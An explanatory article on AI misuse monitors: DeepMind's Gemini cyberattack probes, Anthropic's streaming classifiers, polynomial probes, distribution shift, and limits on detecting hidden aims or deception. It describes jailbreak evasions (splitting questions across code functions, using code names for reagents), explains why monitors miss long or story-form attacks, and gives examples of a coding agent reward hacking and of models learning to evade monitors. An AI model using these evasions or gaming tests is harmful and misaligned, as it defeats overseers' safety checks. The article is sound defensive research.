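Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini show how a monitor can fail on traffic unlike its training data. Kramár and colleagues wanted the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work. For example, a student who asks how attackers exploited a flaw in a famous breach uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to exploit that flaw.

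The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they built by placing a request before, after or between whole code repositories. They also tested the probes on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The table shows the results for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the same requests.

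| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
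| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages token scores over the whole prompt. A harmful request of 20 tokens makes up about 0.002% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores on those tokens barely change the average.

Attention pooling fails on long prompts for a similar reason, even though it gives more weight to the tokens that matter. Suppose each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, a difference of 5 in the exponent. In a prompt of 5,000 tokens, 20 harmful tokens then receive 37% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they receive 0.3%, because the small weights on all the other tokens add up.

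The fix was to limit how far the averaging reaches. The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result:

score = largest value over t of (w_t−9 × s_t−9 + … + w_t × s_t) / (w_t−9 + … + w_t)

Here s is a token's score and w is its attention weight, as in ordinary attention pooling. Text outside a window no longer dilutes what is inside it, so the probe missed only 3% of long attacks even though it was trained only on shorter prompts.

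Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each window had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a 5,000-token prompt would trigger one about 0.5% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. One of the other designs took the highest-scoring token for each of 20 sets of directions. It missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum makes one odd word less likely to set off the alarm.

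Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem. This gave a slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' chips and they had to keep moving data in and out. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The designs they took from it also relied on maximums, and the best did about as well as the rolling attention probe.

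### What the overall error hides

The rolling probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks and story attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though its overall error, in the last column of the table, is only slightly higher. The overall error counts a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a classifier can miss many attacks and still have a low overall error. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the probe outperformed all the language models they tested, but in their results that variant has an error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

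The weighting is sensible for a developer who mainly wants to avoid annoying ordinary users. A developer more worried about determined attackers should pay more attention to the columns for missed attacks. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The probe decided the prompts it scored high or low, and Flash judged the 8% with scores in between. A cheaper version of the combination still beat Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the inference cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products. The study covered only prompts, though, so it doesn't show how well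 such a probe would detect a reply that turns harmful partway through.

### Screening replies as the model writes them

Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), does read replies. It is meant to block jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier that checked the user's prompt and another that checked only the model's reply. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by splitting a question across functions in a program and asking the model to reassemble it. They got past the reply classifier by having the model use code names, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents.

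A classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt can identify what the code names refer to. When the researchers switched to one, paid attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old pair of classifiers. The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair.

A smaller language model reduced the compute needed by screening every conversation first and passing about 10% to the larger model. The smaller model used about a third as much compute per conversation as the larger one, so the two together used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger model on everything. Screening accounted for more than three-quarters of that. A probe that reuses existing activations removes almost all of the screening compute.

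Unlike a probe for finished texts, such a probe has to give a score after every token, so that a reply can be stopped midway. This makes it harder to fit, because each training label applies to an entire exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may turn harmful. Ordinary fitting would treat that paragraph as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which would push the probe towards an uncertain score for it.

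Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging scores over the latest 16 tokens and weighting each position's contribution to the loss by how harmful it looks:

weight of position t ∝ exp(average score at t)

A position with an average score of −4 counts only about 0.1% as much as one with a score of 3. The probe is therefore barely penalised for treating the opening paragraph as harmless, but heavily penalised for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. The averaging stops a single odd word from blocking a reply. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average that weights recent tokens more heavily, because a running average requires storing only one number per conversation.

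On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe performed best when it used activations from every layer, and it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two language-model classifiers did. This suggests that a probe and a text classifier make a better pair than two text classifiers and come closer to meeting the independence assumption, though their errors still overlap somewhat. Because the exchanges were all jailbreak attempts, the result is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms.

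### From the laboratory to Claude's users

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth of the compute of the classifier that read every exchange in full.

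A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million queries. If 100 of the million queries were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the flags would be false. That is still far fewer than the 9,999 false alarms from a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate, and it shows how strict a classifier has to be before it can refuse requests without a person checking.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious vulnerability, and no single jailbreak got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This was the lowest vulnerability rate of any version, but the counts are too small to establish that the probe made the system more robust. At the rate for the earlier version, which used two language models, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Experts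 outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for that earlier version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The results show that the probe cut the computing cost to about an eighth without an obvious loss of protection.

The two companies' systems also divide the work differently. The Gemini probe can decide on its own when its score is clearly high or low, and passes on only the uncertain cases in between. Anthropic's probe can let an exchange through on its own, but every refusal also involves the Haiku classifier. Anthropic's arrangement is safer when a false alarm means a user gets no answer. It takes more compute if many exchanges score high, which is rare in ordinary traffic.

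### More compute only for unclear cases

Both systems need a language model for the difficult cases. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tried to keep the whole process inside the activations by building a probe that can do more or less work depending on the prompt. It starts as an ordinary linear probe on the average activation z, then adds terms of higher degree:

score = b + w · z + Q₂(z) + Q₃(z) + Q₄(z) + Q₅(z)

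Q_k(z) = λ₁ (u₁ · z)^k + … + λ₆₄ (u₆₄ · z)^k

Each Q_k has its own 64 directions u and its own weights λ. A linear probe adds up the evidence from each entry of the activation separately. Q₂ squares sums of entries, which produces products of pairs, so it can respond to a combination, such as a dangerous subject together with a request for instructions, when neither would be alarming alone.

The researchers fitted the terms one at a time and froze the earlier ones, so the score is usable after any number of terms. In use, the probe converts its score to a probability after each term and stops if the probability is below a cutoff τ or above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, the probe stops after the linear part if the probability is 0.04, but continues to Q₂ if it is 0.35.

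On WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, stopping early worked about as well as always using all five degrees, and on average it used only slightly more of the probe's parameters per prompt than the linear part alone. However, the extra terms added little accuracy. At the best layer for each of four models, the full version beat the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The gain was larger, up to 10%, for certain kinds of harmful prompt on some models.

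Early stopping also saves little computation in absolute terms. The full probe has 257 directions where a linear probe has one, but it applies them only once per prompt, to the average activation. With 5,000 entries per activation, that takes about 2.6 million operations, whereas a language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion for every token it reads. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who has no second model available. Because it averages over the entire prompt, it would probably miss a short request in a very long prompt, as Gemini's mean-pooled probe did.

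### When the traffic changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a classifier and the data it is later applied to. Long prompts are one example, and others are less obvious. Oldfield and colleagues' probes scored about 95 to 98 on prompts held back from the training set but only 83 to 89 on the separate test set. Changing the set of prompts therefore affected the scores far more than any of the extra terms did.

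Sometimes a developer can't avoid a shift between the training data and live traffic. Goodfire built probes that label each token by the type of personal information it contains, such as a name or an address. Real examples were too sensitive to use, so Goodfire had to train the probes only on synthetic data and then run them on real data. Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested a milder shift by taking harmless traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing. A new version of the monitored model also causes a shift because its activations will differ, so developers have to check the probe again and probably refit it.

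Some shifts are easy to notice on live traffic. In the example at the start of this section, nearly all the alarms are false, so the number of alarms closely follows the false-positive rate. If a new product doubled that rate to 2%, the number of alarms would roughly double, and the developer would see the increase within a day.

A fall in recall is much harder to see. If attackers found a new style of prompt that cut recall from 95% to 50%, the number of alarms would drop only from 10,094 to 10,049, which is less than it normally varies from day to day. The developer could watch the flag rate for months without learning that the monitor now missed half the attacks. To find out, the developer has to keep testing the monitor on new prompts that are known to be attacks.

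### Why intentions are harder to monitor than requests

The Gemini and Anthropic monitors look for harmful content, which is in the text. Experts can read a prompt, agree on whether it asks for help with an attack, and write thousands more like it. The monitors also mostly don't need to track what the model believes. A probe that detects nerve agent requests by their telltale wording is still useful as long as attackers can't easily avoid that wording.

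A monitor for a model's intentions has none of these advantages. Its labels depend on what the model believes, and real cases are rare. Detectors that catch lies a model was prompted to tell did much worse on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie. Confounds also do more harm here, because two models can write the same sentence for different reasons.

A coding agent can reward hack by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. People can label this behaviour from the code, and a probe trained on their labels may learn to spot it. But a high score from that probe does not establish that the model represents its behaviour as cheating, since the probe could be reacting to the unusual code. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing runs in which the agent writes identical code with and without permission to do so. They could then strengthen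 the activation direction that separates the two sets of runs and see whether the agent stops writing such code. The comparison would support the claim that the model encodes the lack of permission, and the intervention would test whether it uses that information.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by monitoring for unauthorised actions and leaving motive to a later stage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the lowest layer and need only pick out what deserves a closer look. Above them are a language-model reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat it. Checks like these can reveal a fall in recall.

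Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection without stopping the monitored behaviour.

### How much weight monitors can bear

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work. In the December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Lindsey explains that it now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that monitors which read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models improve. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Since these monitors still need evaluation, the team evidently doesn't regard their reliability as settled.

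Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real problem. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda, named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that had influenced him.

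The Gemini probes suit this approach. Nobody needs to know exactly what a probe responds to if it catches attacks that resemble the real ones and rarely flags other users. The approach is harder to apply to deception. A proxy task is useful only if success on it predicts success on the real problem, and nobody has enough genuine cases of strategic deception to check that.

Nanda had argued earlier in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. That view is compatible with the Gemini probe paper, which he co-wrote. A monitor that catches most attacks is worth running because each attack it stops is a gain. Using a monitor to show that a model is safe requires much greater reliability, because the developer then treats the absence of alerts as evidence of safety.

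Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. The developer runs a monitor that would detect such an aim half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. To bring it below 1%, the monitor would have to detect more than 90% of hidden aims, and the developer would need good evidence that it did.

Such evidence is scarce for all kinds of monitoring methods. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many of these methods are new, their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.
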